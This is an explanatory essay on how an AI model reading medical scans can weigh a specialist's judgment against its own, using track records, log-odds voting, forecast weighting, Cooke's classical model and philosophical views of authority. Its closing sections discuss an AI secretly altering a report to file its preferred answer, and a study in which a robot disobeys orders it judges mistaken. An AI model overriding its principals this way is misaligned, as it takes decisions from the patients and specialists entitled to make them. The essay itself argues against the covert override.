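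Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, among other methods. In their simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. But without further assumptions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible results when the judge may have seen something missing from the data. A specialist who examines patients in person often has such information.

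When outcomes are missing, it is tempting to use other experts' opinions instead. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who had survived a cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, mostly because doctors had withdrawn life support or another condition had intervened. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chance of recovery.

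Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as the truth. When they trained their model to match the experts more closely, it generally became less accurate on patients whose outcomes were known. Scoring a specialist against colleagues' opinions would reward agreement, even penalizing the specialist for being right when the colleagues were wrong. The hospital would do better to follow up a random sample of the patients the specialist cleared, for example with a second scan some months later.

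### What a model can know about the person

Most people who disagree with a model have no scored record, so trusting them requires other evidence. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five sources of evidence for a novice choosing between two experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

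A model that reads scans produces its own readings, so it is not a novice. Goldman describes scientists judging one another partly by their own views of the subject. If the model scored the specialist against its own readings, the two would agree on 43 of the fifty scans, and the specialist's accuracy would come out at 86%. The five scans that only the specialist read correctly would count as the specialist's mistakes. The model needs answers from another source to find out that someone is better than it is.

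Goldman's solution for novices also works here, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there will know when the day comes. Similarly, a biopsy can show whether someone read a scan correctly. Goldman thinks that track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence, although a novice can seldom get them. A juror can't investigate how often each expert witness has been right, and a model talking to a stranger has much the same problem.

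Even an accurate record can mislead if it gives only a total score. Goldman points out that people can answer yes-or-no questions correctly by luck, whereas nobody lands a spacecraft on the moon by guessing. If only three of the fifty patients had the disease, someone with no skill could get 47 right by calling every scan clear. The record should therefore show the specialist's results separately for patients with and without the disease.

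Models can use arguments better than novices can. If the specialist explains that a shadow is an old surgical scar, the model can check the scan again. If it then changes its answer because of what the scan shows, it hasn't deferred. Goldman also accepts that a novice can infer expertise from how someone argues, for example if they answer every objection and their opponent answers none. But he warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are, and anyone can now get a language model to write a fluent rebuttal.

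Goldman uses probabilities to show that agreement among experts is useful only if their opinions are partly independent. Suppose a second radiologist agrees with the specialist 80% of the time, whether the specialist is right or wrong. The second opinion then adds nothing, however accurate the second radiologist is. If the second radiologist agreed only 40% of the time when the specialist was wrong, agreement would double the odds that the specialist is right. For the same reason, the agreement of a hundred followers of one teacher may add nothing to the teacher's own opinion.

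A person's interests are often easier to discover than their accuracy. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model could reasonably give less weight to advice to operate from someone who is paid for each operation, but a person with no such interest may still be bad at reading scans.

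Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A medical board certifies doctors who have mastered the methods and facts that the board considers essential. Certification, like a job title, doesn't show how often a doctor is right about rare scans. Experience may not show this either. In the bail study, the judges who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as those who did not.

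If the model's only information about someone is that they are a qualified radiologist, its best estimate of their accuracy on rare scans is the prior from the start of this calculation. That is the radiologists' average of 85%, slightly below the model's own 87.1%. The estimate should be lower if the credential is unverified. For example, if half the people who tell the model they are radiologists really are, and the others would be right 70% of the time, the estimate falls to 77.5%.

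| What the model knows about the person | Estimated accuracy on rare scans |
|---|---|
| They claim to be a radiologist | 77.5% |
| The hospital confirms that they are a radiologist | 85.0% |
| They also have a scored record of 47 out of 50 | 91.4% |
| For comparison, the model itself | 87.1% |

On these figures, only the scored record justifies preferring the person's judgment to the model's. If the average radiologist were better than the model on rare scans, the first two rows would change and a credential would be enough.

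A user who tells the model that they got 47 of their last 50 scans right is only making another claim, and presenting oneself as an expert can also make the model sycophantic. The record counts only if the hospital keeps it where the user can't edit it and confirms, through a login or similar check, that the record is the user's.

Goldman adds that experts with proven records can vouch for people they have trained. If the specialist recommends a former student, the model can start with a higher estimate for the student than for an average radiologist. If the model gives that starting estimate the same weight as 20 scored scans, the student's own results will count for as much as the recommendation once the hospital has scored 20 of their readings.

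## Combining the model's judgment with the expert's

Once the hospital has estimated how accurate the specialist and the model are on rare scans, it can calculate which is more likely to be right when they disagree. The simplest calculation uses the raw rates from the record, 94% for the specialist and 88% for the model. It assumes that their errors are independent, that half of all rare scans show the disease, and that each is equally accurate on scans with and without it.

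### Adding up log-odds

Suppose the model reads a scan as disease and the specialist reads it as clear. One of them must be right. The probability that the specialist is right and the model wrong is 0.94 × 0.12 = 0.113, and the probability of the reverse is 0.88 × 0.06 = 0.053. When they disagree, the specialist is therefore right with probability

0.113 / (0.113 + 0.053) = 0.68

which is close to the five in seven in the record.

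In log-odds, this calculation is a subtraction. The specialist's 2.75 minus the model's 1.99 leaves 0.76, or odds of about 2.1 to 1 in the specialist's favour. When the two agree, the hospital adds their log-odds instead and gets 4.74, or odds of 115 to 1, so an answer they share should be right 99.1% of the time.

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) showed that, under these assumptions, the same method is optimal for any number of judges. The method weights each vote by the log-odds of the voter's accuracy and picks the side with the larger total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. For any split of the votes, either everyone who voted for disease is right and everyone else is wrong, or the reverse. The side whose voters' odds have the larger product is more likely to be right,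 and that side also has the larger sum of log-odds.

A second radiologist who is right on 85% of rare scans has log-odds of 1.73. If this radiologist and the model both see disease and the specialist does not, their total of 3.73 outweighs the specialist's 2.75, and the specialist has only a 0.27 probability of being right. Combining the three votes this way would give the right answer on 96.8% of rare scans, compared with 94% for the specialist alone.

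With only two readers, the specialist's reading always outweighs the model's, so the model's reading affects how sure the hospital should be but never which answer it chooses. The model can improve on the specialist's answers only if it can tell which of its own readings are unusually reliable.

### The case-by-case rule

Calibrated confidence provides that information. Suppose the model is 99% sure that a scan shows disease. Its log-odds on this scan are 4.60, well above its average of 1.99. If the specialist calls the scan clear, the model is right with probability

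(0.99 × 0.06) / (0.99 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.94) = 0.86

The hospital should follow the model when its confidence exceeds the specialist's accuracy on such cases, which here is 94%, and otherwise follow the specialist. In the earlier example, the model put the probability of disease at 80% and the specialist called the scan clear, so the hospital should follow the specialist. Combining the two judgments gives a 20% probability of disease.

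Suppose the model has 99% confidence on half of the rare scans and 77% on the other half, which averages 88%. Under the rule, the hospital follows the model on the first half and the specialist on the second. It is then right on 96.5% of all the rare scans and needs the specialist for only half of them.

The accuracy estimates that allow for luck are 91.4% for the specialist and 87.1% for the model. With these estimates, the cutoff falls to 91.4%, and the specialist is right in 61% of ordinary disagreements, down from 68%.

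This adjustment is essential when records are very short. The specialist read all four scans of patients with earlier surgery correctly, and an accuracy of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the model could not outweigh the specialist on the fifth scan, however confident it was. Berend and Kontorovich consider giving each judge a weight of accuracy minus one half when records are short. That avoids infinite weights, but it can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert. Their Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, as the hospital did when it estimated the specialist's accuracy on these patients at 87.5%, which gives log-odds of 1.95.

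### Errors that go together

The calculation so far assumed that both readers are wrong on 0.72% of scans, as independence implies. If their errors tend to occur together, the same two accuracy rates have different implications:

| Scans that both get wrong | Specialist right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72% (independent errors) | 68% | 99.1% |
| 2% (the rate in the record) | 71% | 97.7% |
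| 6% (the model shares all the specialist's errors) | 100% | 93.6% |

The more the model's errors overlap with the specialist's, the less weight the hospital should give to their agreement, and the more it should favour the specialist when they disagree. In the last row, an answer they share is slightly less likely to be correct than the specialist's answers overall.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study language models whose errors partly depend on something they share, such as the difficulty of the question. If every model is right with probability α and the shared factor produces a correlation of ρ in the hidden scores behind their errors, the error rate of even an unlimited number of models can't fall below

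Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.88 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 4.8%, not much better than the specialist's 6%. With independent errors it would be zero.

Correcting for the overlap is also hard. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of language models on MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A simple majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, 22 percentage points lower than if the models' errors had been independent. Weighting the votes by accuracy raised this only to 72.2%. Weights that accounted for the correlations closed a fifth of the gap on another test but did worse than a simple majority on a third test.

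### Overconfidence and uneven experts

The case-by-case rule also fails if the model is overconfident. Suppose the model still reports 99% confidence on half of the rare scans, but is right on only 90% of those and on 86% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 88%. The hospital now follows the model on scans where the specialist is better, and gets 92% right, which is worse than if it had followed the specialist every time.

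The hospital can check by counting how often the model was right on rare scans when it reported 99%, but fifty scans may be too few. Suppose the model reported 99% on 25 of them and got all 25 right. A model that is right 94% of the time in such cases, no more often than the specialist, would still have a 21% chance of getting all 25 right.

The specialist's accuracy can also vary from scan to scan. If the specialist is right on only 80% of blurred scans, a model with calibrated confidence of 90% on a blurred scan should keep its answer, even though 90% is below the specialist's average. Choosing between the two by the model's confidence helps less when both find the same scans hard. Suppose the specialist is right on 98% of the scans where the model is 99% sure and on 90% of the others. The specialist's average is still 94%, but choosing by the model's confidence now gives 94.5%, a gain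 of half a point compared with two and a half points in the earlier example.

One of the specialist's verdicts may also be stronger evidence than the other. Suppose that one scan in eight shows the disease, and that the specialist recognises 80% of the diseased scans and 96% of the clear ones. Overall accuracy is 94%, as before. But the specialist says "clear" for 96% of clear scans and 20% of diseased ones, so that verdict multiplies the odds that a scan is clear by 0.96/0.20 = 4.8, not by the 15.7 in the simple calculation. If the model's own probability of disease is 80%, a "clear" verdict should lower it to 45%, whereas the simple rule, which uses only overall accuracy, would lower it too far, to 20%.

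A hospital with thousands of scored cases could avoid these assumptions by training a learning-to-defer system to learn the rule from the data. A hospital with fifty cases has to rely on assumptions and check them where it can.

### Weighting numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, such as the width of a tumour in millimetres, the specialist's and the model's estimates can be combined in a weighted average. Suppose neither tends to overestimate or underestimate, and their errors are independent, with standard deviations of 2 mm for the specialist and 3 mm for the model. The best weights are then proportional to one over the variance (the square of the standard deviation). This gives 1/4 for the specialist and 1/9 for the model, or 69% and 31% after scaling them to add up to one. If the specialist estimates 20 mm and the model 26 mm, the combined estimate is 21.8 mm. Its error has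 a standard deviation of 1.66 mm, which is smaller than that of either estimate alone.

The economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed in 1969 how to allow for correlation. If the specialist's weight is w and the model's is 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σₛ² + (1 − w)²σₘ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₛσₘ

where σₛ and σₘ are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The value of w that makes this smallest is

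w = (σₘ² − ρσₛσₘ) / (σₛ² + σₘ² − 2ρσₛσₘ)

| Correlation | Specialist's weight | Model's weight | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.66 mm |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.96 mm |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 mm |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | −0.24 | 1.95 mm |

The model's weight turns negative once the correlation between the two readers' errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 2/3. At a correlation of 0.8, if the expert estimates 20 mm and the model 26 mm, the best combined estimate is 18.6 mm, lower than both. This is because the two usually err in the same direction and the model errs by more, so when the model's estimate is higher, both are probably too high.

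Correlations this high can occur in practice. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) reports that forecast errors are almost always positively correlated, often highly. But setting a negative weight requires knowing the correlation accurately, and a short record gives only a rough estimate. According to *Too similar to combine?*, the estimated weights then have large variances, which is why forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. The paper instead uses the data to choose the lowest permitted weight. For the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, this improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

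Such gains are unusual. The economist Graham Elliott calls it a basic puzzle in forecasting that simple averages do so well against theoretically better weights. He notes that Bates and Granger also saw this and considered methods that ignored the correlations between errors. With 50 tumours on record, the hospital would probably do best to use inverse-variance weights, and to lean further towards the specialist if the model's and specialist's errors are clearly correlated.

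### Cooke's classical model

An expert can also give a range to show their uncertainty. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for weighting such judgments, which he calls the classical model. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. One seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. For each question, the expert gives three numbers that, in their judgment, the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is calibrated, about 90% of the true values should fall between the lowest and highest numbers, with half of those on each side of the middle number.

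Cooke scores each expert in two ways. Statistical accuracy is the p-value from a test of whether the true values fell into the four intervals as often as they should have. With 20 seed questions, two should fall outside the expert's 90% ranges. If two do and everything else is evenly split, the score is 1. With four outside it is 0.62, and with eight it is 0.006. The information score measures how narrow the ranges are compared with a wide background range. An expert's weight is proportional to

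statistical accuracy × information

but is zero if the statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined judgment the best score. Since statistical accuracy can vary by a factor of thousands and information usually varies much less, narrow ranges can't rescue an expert whose ranges are often wrong.

These weights scored better than equal weights in 44 of the first 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison set and tested the weights on the same questions, and that it judged the results by the score Cooke's method is designed to improve.

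Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, dealt with the first objection by setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 newer studies. An update by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, raised the count to 42 of 49. The weighted combinations had lower statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but did better overall because their ranges were narrower.

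Earlier tests had given mixed results. One found Cooke's weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, and another found no significant difference over 40 studies. These tests removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and predicted the missing answer. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights, using a coin as an example. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the two deserve equal weight. But removing a tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combination gives heads a 68% chance when it has to predict a tail. Removing a head likewise favors the second expert when the combination has to predict a head.

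The argument is sound, but Cooke is defending his own method, and his tests still use his own score. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) provides an indirect check with a different score. Across the 45 older studies, its Bayesian method had a 99.9% probability of being better than equal weights, but only a 66% probability of being better than Cooke's weights. Cooke's weights therefore probably beat equal weights too.

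The weights matter less for a single best estimate. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle numbers gave errors 65% larger than Cooke's weights did, and 46% larger than combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Equal weights on the ranges therefore gave errors only about 13% larger than Cooke's weights did, so most of the improvement came from using the ranges.

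The method does best when one expert is clearly good. In the 49 studies, the weighted combination averaged 2.0 times the score of equal weighting when the best expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times otherwise. To check that such experts were not just lucky, Cooke and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. The original panel's average statistical accuracy exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected if differences between experts were only noise.

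Seed questions can mislead when their answers depend on each other. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that one shared surprise can push many true values outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. In his simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Similarly, fifty scans from one badly adjusted scanner would be weaker evidence of the specialist's skill than fifty from different machines.

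Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted the idea to seven language models answering exam questions. For each subject, they weighted each model by the geometric mean of the probabilities it had given to the correct answers on seed questions. On the MMLU test, the combination was right on 94.3% of questions, compared with 93.3% when each model kept a single weight across subjects, 92.1% when all models had equal weights and 93.5% for the best single model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it beat equal weights by four points but fell 0.2 points short of the best single model. The gain from separate weights suggests that the models had useful strengths in particular subjects, but when combining three strong models, all the methods performed about the same.

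Colson and Cooke object to scoring experts on each question and adding up the scores, because an expert who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads gets the same total whether 50 or all 100 come up heads.

### Experts who judge only some cases

So far the hospital has set its weights from a finished record. It could also adjust them after every scan, but the specialist reads only rare ones, so the specialist's total score can't be compared with the model's. Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997) solved this problem in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* with an algorithm for predictors that may abstain. They call a predictor awake when it gives a prediction and asleep when it doesn't. A predictor can be a person or a simple rule, such as one that classifies news articles containing a particular word.

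Every predictor starts with a weight, and the weights add up to one. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm averages the probabilities from the predictors that are awake, in proportion to their weights.
2. It observes the outcome.
3. It multiplies each awake predictor's weight by the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that the average gave to it. Sleeping predictors keep their weights.

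Here are three rounds in which the model and the specialist start with equal weights. The specialist's verdict of "clear" counts as a 6% probability of disease.

| Scan | Model's probability of disease | Specialist's probability of disease | Combined probability | Outcome | New weights (model, specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rare) | 80% | 6% | 43% | Clear | 0.18, 0.82 |
| 2 (common) | 97% | Asleep | 97% | Disease | 0.18, 0.82 |
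| 3 (rare) | 99% | 6% | 22% | Disease | 0.78, 0.22 |

On the first scan, the model gives the actual outcome a probability of 20% and the specialist gives it 94%, so the average is 57%. The model's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.20/0.57 = 0.18 and the specialist's becomes 0.5 × 0.94/0.57 = 0.82. On the second scan, the specialist is asleep, so the average is the model's own prediction and the model's weight doesn't change. The model gains no weight against the specialist while the specialist is asleep, no matter how many common scans it reads correctly. On the third scan, the specialist makes a confident mistake, which reverses most of the earlier shift in the specialist's favor.

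The algorithm comes with a guarantee. The loss on each scan is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a confident mistake costs a lot. For any one predictor, counting only the scans on which it is awake,

algorithm's total loss ≤ predictor's total loss + ln(1 / predictor's starting weight)

With a starting weight of one half, the extra term is ln 2 = 0.69. That is the maximum for the whole sequence, however many scans it has. On the two rare scans above, the algorithm's loss is 2.06, the model's is 1.62 and the specialist's is 2.88. The algorithm's loss is 0.44 higher than the model's, which is within the limit.

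The guarantee doesn't require independent errors, calibrated confidence or stable accuracy, but the algorithm needs the outcome of every scan it learns from, so it can't solve the problem of missing biopsies. Freund and colleagues also extend the method to cases where the best predictor changes over time, even if the number of changes isn't known in advance. A hospital could use this extension when it installs a new version of the model.

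Because the algorithm assumes so little, it can only average the model's and the specialist's predictions. Its prediction always lies between theirs, even when both are fairly sure of the same answer. Adding their log-odds would make it surer than either in that case. On the third scan, the algorithm gave a 22% probability of disease, while the log-odds rule would have given 86%.

The hospital can add the log-odds rule as a third predictor that is active on rare scans. If all three start with a weight of one third, the algorithm's total loss on those scans will be at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more than the best predictor's. If errors are independent and the model's confidence is calibrated, the log-odds rule should gain most of the weight over time. If the model is overconfident, the weight can move to the specialist.

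## Believing the expert and letting the expert decide

A hospital that adds log-odds treats the specialist's verdict as evidence to combine with the model's reading. Some philosophers think this misunderstands authority, and that someone who has found a better judge should stop counting their own reasons. Even if the hospital knows what to believe about a scan, it still has to settle who decides what happens to the patient, which may be neither the specialist nor the model.

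### Replacing one's own reasons

The argument for setting one's own reasons aside began in political philosophy. Joseph Raz argued that a person has authority over you if you would better follow the reasons that already apply to you by obeying that person than by deciding for yourself. In his standard example, two people who can't settle a dispute take it to an arbitrator, who considers the reasons on both sides and gives a ruling. If they then weigh the ruling against their original arguments, the dispute remains unsettled, so the ruling is useful only if it replaces those arguments.

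The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. On her view, an authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and it replaces one's other reasons on the question instead of adding to them, which she calls preemption. The reason also doesn't depend on what the authority believes, so a model that adopts the specialist's "clear" on these terms would also have adopted "disease".

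The follower's own judgment still matters in choosing whom to follow. Zagzebski's test is whether I conscientiously judge that a belief taken from an authority is more likely to survive my own reflection than one I work out myself. She therefore thinks that believing on authority is compatible with intellectual autonomy, and even follows from it.

The arithmetic supports her. Following the specialist on all fifty scans gives 47 right answers. The model and the specialist disagree on seven scans, and if the model overruled the specialist on a random half of those, it could expect 45.5 right answers. If it instead overruled at random two times in seven, the rate at which the specialist is wrong when they disagree, it could expect 46.1.

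But the model need not overrule the specialist at random. In an earlier example, it was justifiably 99% sure on half of the rare scans, and following its own reading on those raised the joint accuracy from 94% to 96.5%. A defender of preemption can reply that the specialist is not an authority for the model on those scans, since the model does better on them. That reply is consistent with Zagzebski's test, but it concedes that the model has to consult its own reasons before it knows whether to set them aside, because it can identify those scans only by reading them.

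### Counting the expert as evidence

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks of an expert as an adviser whose word is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Lange's "total evidence" view is similar.

This view works better when the model and the expert agree. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption has especially bad results when a person and an authority already believe the same thing. Suppose the model is 99% sure that a scan shows disease, and a specialist who is right 94% of the time says "disease". If the specialist's word replaces the model's reasons, the agreement lowers the model's confidence to 94%. If their errors are independent, its confidence should rise to 99.9%.

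Disagreement causes the opposite error, overconfidence. When the model has its usual 88% confidence and the specialist contradicts it, the specialist is right 68% of the time, but a model that has discarded its own reading will report 94% confidence in the specialist's answer. The model picks that answer whether or not it keeps its own reading, so a count of right answers would not show the difference. The difference would matter to a doctor who uses the reported confidence to decide whether to order another test.

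*Preemptive Authority* explains Lackey's best-known objection: if the expert's judgment is the only reason that counts, the follower seems to have no grounds for rejecting even an outrageous claim. For example, the specialist might report disease in an organ that a surgeon removed years ago. A defender can answer that preemption covers reasons about the diagnosis, not reasons to doubt that the specialist is exercising any expertise at the moment. The missing organ suggests that the specialist opened the wrong file. This answer works for the missing organ, but most doubtful verdicts are less clear. When the model finds a reading merely very odd, its evidence that the specialist has slipped is the same as its evidence about the scan.

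In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey adds the moral worry that people who set their own reasons aside are easy for a malicious expert to exploit. If a specialist with a real record of accuracy started calling scans clear whenever a certain insurer would otherwise have to pay, a model that ignored its own readings would have no grounds for suspicion until the outcomes were known.

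The strongest argument for Zagzebski's view is that weighing evidence helps only those who weigh it well. The overconfident model in the earlier example got 92% of rare scans right by relying on its own confidence, and would have got 94% by following the specialist every time. The model also risks double counting if it treats the shadow as new evidence for its own reading, because the specialist has already taken the shadow into account.

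Someone who treats the expert's opinion as evidence can allow for both problems by discounting their own confidence and giving less weight to reasons the expert shares. If the model repeats all of the specialist's mistakes and adds some of its own, its reading deserves no weight, and weighing gives the same answer as preemption. Preemption is then a special case of weighing. It is also a sensible fallback for a model that doesn't know how far to trust its own confidence.

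In any case, Raz's argument may not apply to belief. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) argues that authority over belief is too unlike political authority for Zagzebski's extension to succeed. One relevant difference is that the two parties to a dispute need a single ruling, while a person can be 68% confident in a claim without anyone else having to share that confidence.

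### Knowing more and reasoning better

How the model should respond also depends on what makes the specialist better. In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished "database-experts", who deserve deference because they have more information, from "analyst-experts", who deserve it because they are better at judging what information implies.

If the specialist outperforms the model because of surgical notes that the model can't open, the specialist is a database-expert, and the model should ask what the notes contain. Until it finds out, it can adopt the specialist's probability unchanged only if the specialist has all the model's information. It couldn't do so if, for example, it alone had seen a five-year-old scan with the same shadow on it.

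In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) says that deferring completely to how an adviser responds to evidence means believing what you expect they would believe if they had your extra evidence too. He calls an adviser treated this way a guru. By this rule, the model would have to estimate what the specialist would make of the old scan, although showing it to them would be more reliable.

A model that has all of an analyst-expert's facts may still be worse at judging what they mean. The model and the specialist may both see that a shadow on a scan has a feathered edge but disagree about its significance. Suppose the model thinks the edge is irrelevant and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. The specialist says that feathered edges are nine times as common in scars as in disease. If the model accepts that ratio and keeps the rest of its own reading, the odds become 4 to 9, and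 the probability of disease falls to 31%. The model has then deferred on one step of the reasoning instead of on the whole verdict. If the edge was the specialist's only reason for calling the scan clear, the model shouldn't lower its estimate again because of that verdict.

The model can check some steps itself, such as whether the edge is feathered. If it could check every step that reliably, as it might with a mathematical proof, it would not need to consider who made the argument.

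The nine-to-one ratio is harder to check. It comes from experience with scans that the model misreads twice as often as the specialist does. If the ratio seems implausible to the model, that impression should count for little, because the model is the weaker judge of these scans. Past scans with known outcomes would be a much better test. The model also shouldn't put too much weight on a poor explanation. Someone who recognises a pattern reliably may describe it badly, and the specialist's record covers only the accuracy of their readings.

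The hospital can get some idea of which kind of expert it has by giving the model the notes and having it read the fifty scans again. If its score rises from 44 to 47, the specialist probably led because the model lacked information, though three scans are weak evidence. If the score stays at 44, the specialist probably reads the images better.

### Trusting someone with any decision

Philosophers have also tried to define deference to an expert's probabilities. Under the most familiar principle, Reflection, if the expert's probability for a claim is x, yours should be x too. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show that this principle fails for modest experts, who are not certain that they deserve deference.

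For example, suppose the model defers to whoever is the best radiologist in the hospital. The specialist is in fact the best, but is only 90% sure of it. When the model learns that the best radiologist's opinions are the specialist's, it becomes certain that the specialist is the best. But Reflection requires it to match the best radiologist's confidence on every question, including who the best radiologist is, so it would have to be both 100% and 90% sure that the specialist is the best.

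A later version, New Reflection, avoids the contradiction by asking what the expert would think after learning that they are the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this version is too permissive, because it allows you to defer to someone you regard as an anti-expert, a person whose opinion points away from the truth.

Their own principle falls between the two. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

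your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, must be at least t

If X is whether the patient has the disease, and you learn that the expert is at least 80% confident that they do, you should be at least 80% confident too, and you may be more confident. Someone who always says "80%" and is right 94% of the time can still satisfy this principle, but they violate Reflection because you should be more confident in their answers than they are.

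Dorst and colleagues prove that the principle is equivalent to two other conditions. One is that you would rather base any decision on the expert's opinions than on your own. The other is that you always expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

The specialist doesn't meet the demanding standard of "any decision" once the model has read the scan. Suppose the model puts the probability of disease at 80% and the specialist calls the scan clear, which leaves a combined probability of 20%. The specialist's answer is then more likely to be right about whether the patient has the disease. But if the decision is whether to do a biopsy, and finding the disease does nine times as much good as a needless biopsy does harm, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. The specialist's own figure of 6% is below that threshold, but the combined 20% is above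 it, so the model would be right to recommend a biopsy whichever way the specialist read the scan.

Someone's better record on a class of cases justifies using their answers for some purposes but not others. For example, the model could trust a specialist on which diagnosis is more likely, but not on whether a small remaining risk is worth investigating.

### Who is entitled to decide

The biopsy calculation assumed that finding the disease was worth nine times the cost of a needless biopsy. Another patient may dread the procedure, or be too ill to benefit much from treatment, so that finding the disease is worth only twice the cost. A biopsy then makes sense only if the probability of disease is above one in three, so at 20% this patient should refuse it. The two patients can agree about the scan and still be right to choose differently, because the choice also depends on what each patient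 cares about, and neither the model's accuracy nor the specialist's determines that.

A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if a good enough model could also learn the patient's preferences and choose better than the patient would. Consent is more than a way of finding out what is good for the patient, because it is their body and they bear the consequences.

The specialist has no personal stake in the patient's health, but has a claim to decide because the hospital has made them responsible for the report. If the report is wrong, they may have to explain it and could lose their licence. A model faces no comparable consequences. If the hospital let the model overrule the specialist but kept the specialist's name on the report, the specialist would answer for a decision they hadn't made. The hospital could reasonably take responsibility for the model's readings itself,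 but the model shouldn't make that change on its own by filing its preferred answer.

These entitlements have limits. The patient can refuse treatment but can't have the laboratory falsify a result. The specialist's authority to interpret the scan doesn't by itself include the authority to decide whether the patient has surgery.

Someone can be right about all the facts and still ask for something the model should refuse. Suppose the specialist correctly calls a scan clear and tells the model to record that it reached the same conclusion independently. If it did not, the record would be false. A toxicologist may know far better than any model which dose of a poison would escape detection, and that knowledge makes a request for help with a poisoning more alarming. In a milder case, the specialist may be right that a patient's risk is low and propose skipping the follow-up to save the department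 money. The model can accept the risk estimate and still object that nobody has asked the patient.

If the model objects, the person still makes the decision. Declining to help goes further, though the person can usually still act without the model. If the model secretly changed the file, it would be taking the decision for itself, and it would not be entitled to do that even if it had read the scan very accurately.

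### When departing from orders helps

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues used a mathematical model to study whether a robot should always follow orders. In the model, a person gives orders to a robot that can't observe the person's aims directly. One kind of robot follows every order. The other treats all the orders so far as evidence of the person's aims and does whatever best serves its estimate of them.

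A robot can improve on obedience only if the person sometimes orders something that isn't best for them. For example, someone might face the same choice ten times and order the option they prefer every time except the eighth. A robot that always obeys gives them what they want nine times. A robot that learns from their previous orders has seen seven consistent ones by then, so it treats the eighth as a mistake, disobeys it, and gets all ten right. Milli and colleagues conclude that a robot with a perfect model of the person can always do better than blind obedience.

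The conclusion reverses if the robot's model of the person leaves out something they care about. Suppose the robot chooses between medical treatments and represents them only by how long patients survive. A patient who has always chosen the treatment with the longest survival now orders one with shorter survival so they can stay at home. The robot can't represent staying at home, so it can only explain the order as a mistake, and it overrules a correct choice. In the paper, robots missing such features obey less than they should.

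Adding irrelevant features to the robot's model has the opposite effect. A robot that thinks the patient might care about the colour of the pills has more ways to explain a surprising order, so it obeys more often, though it still does better than one that always obeys. The authors therefore recommend giving the robot a more complex model of the person than seems necessary, so that it errs on the side of obedience.

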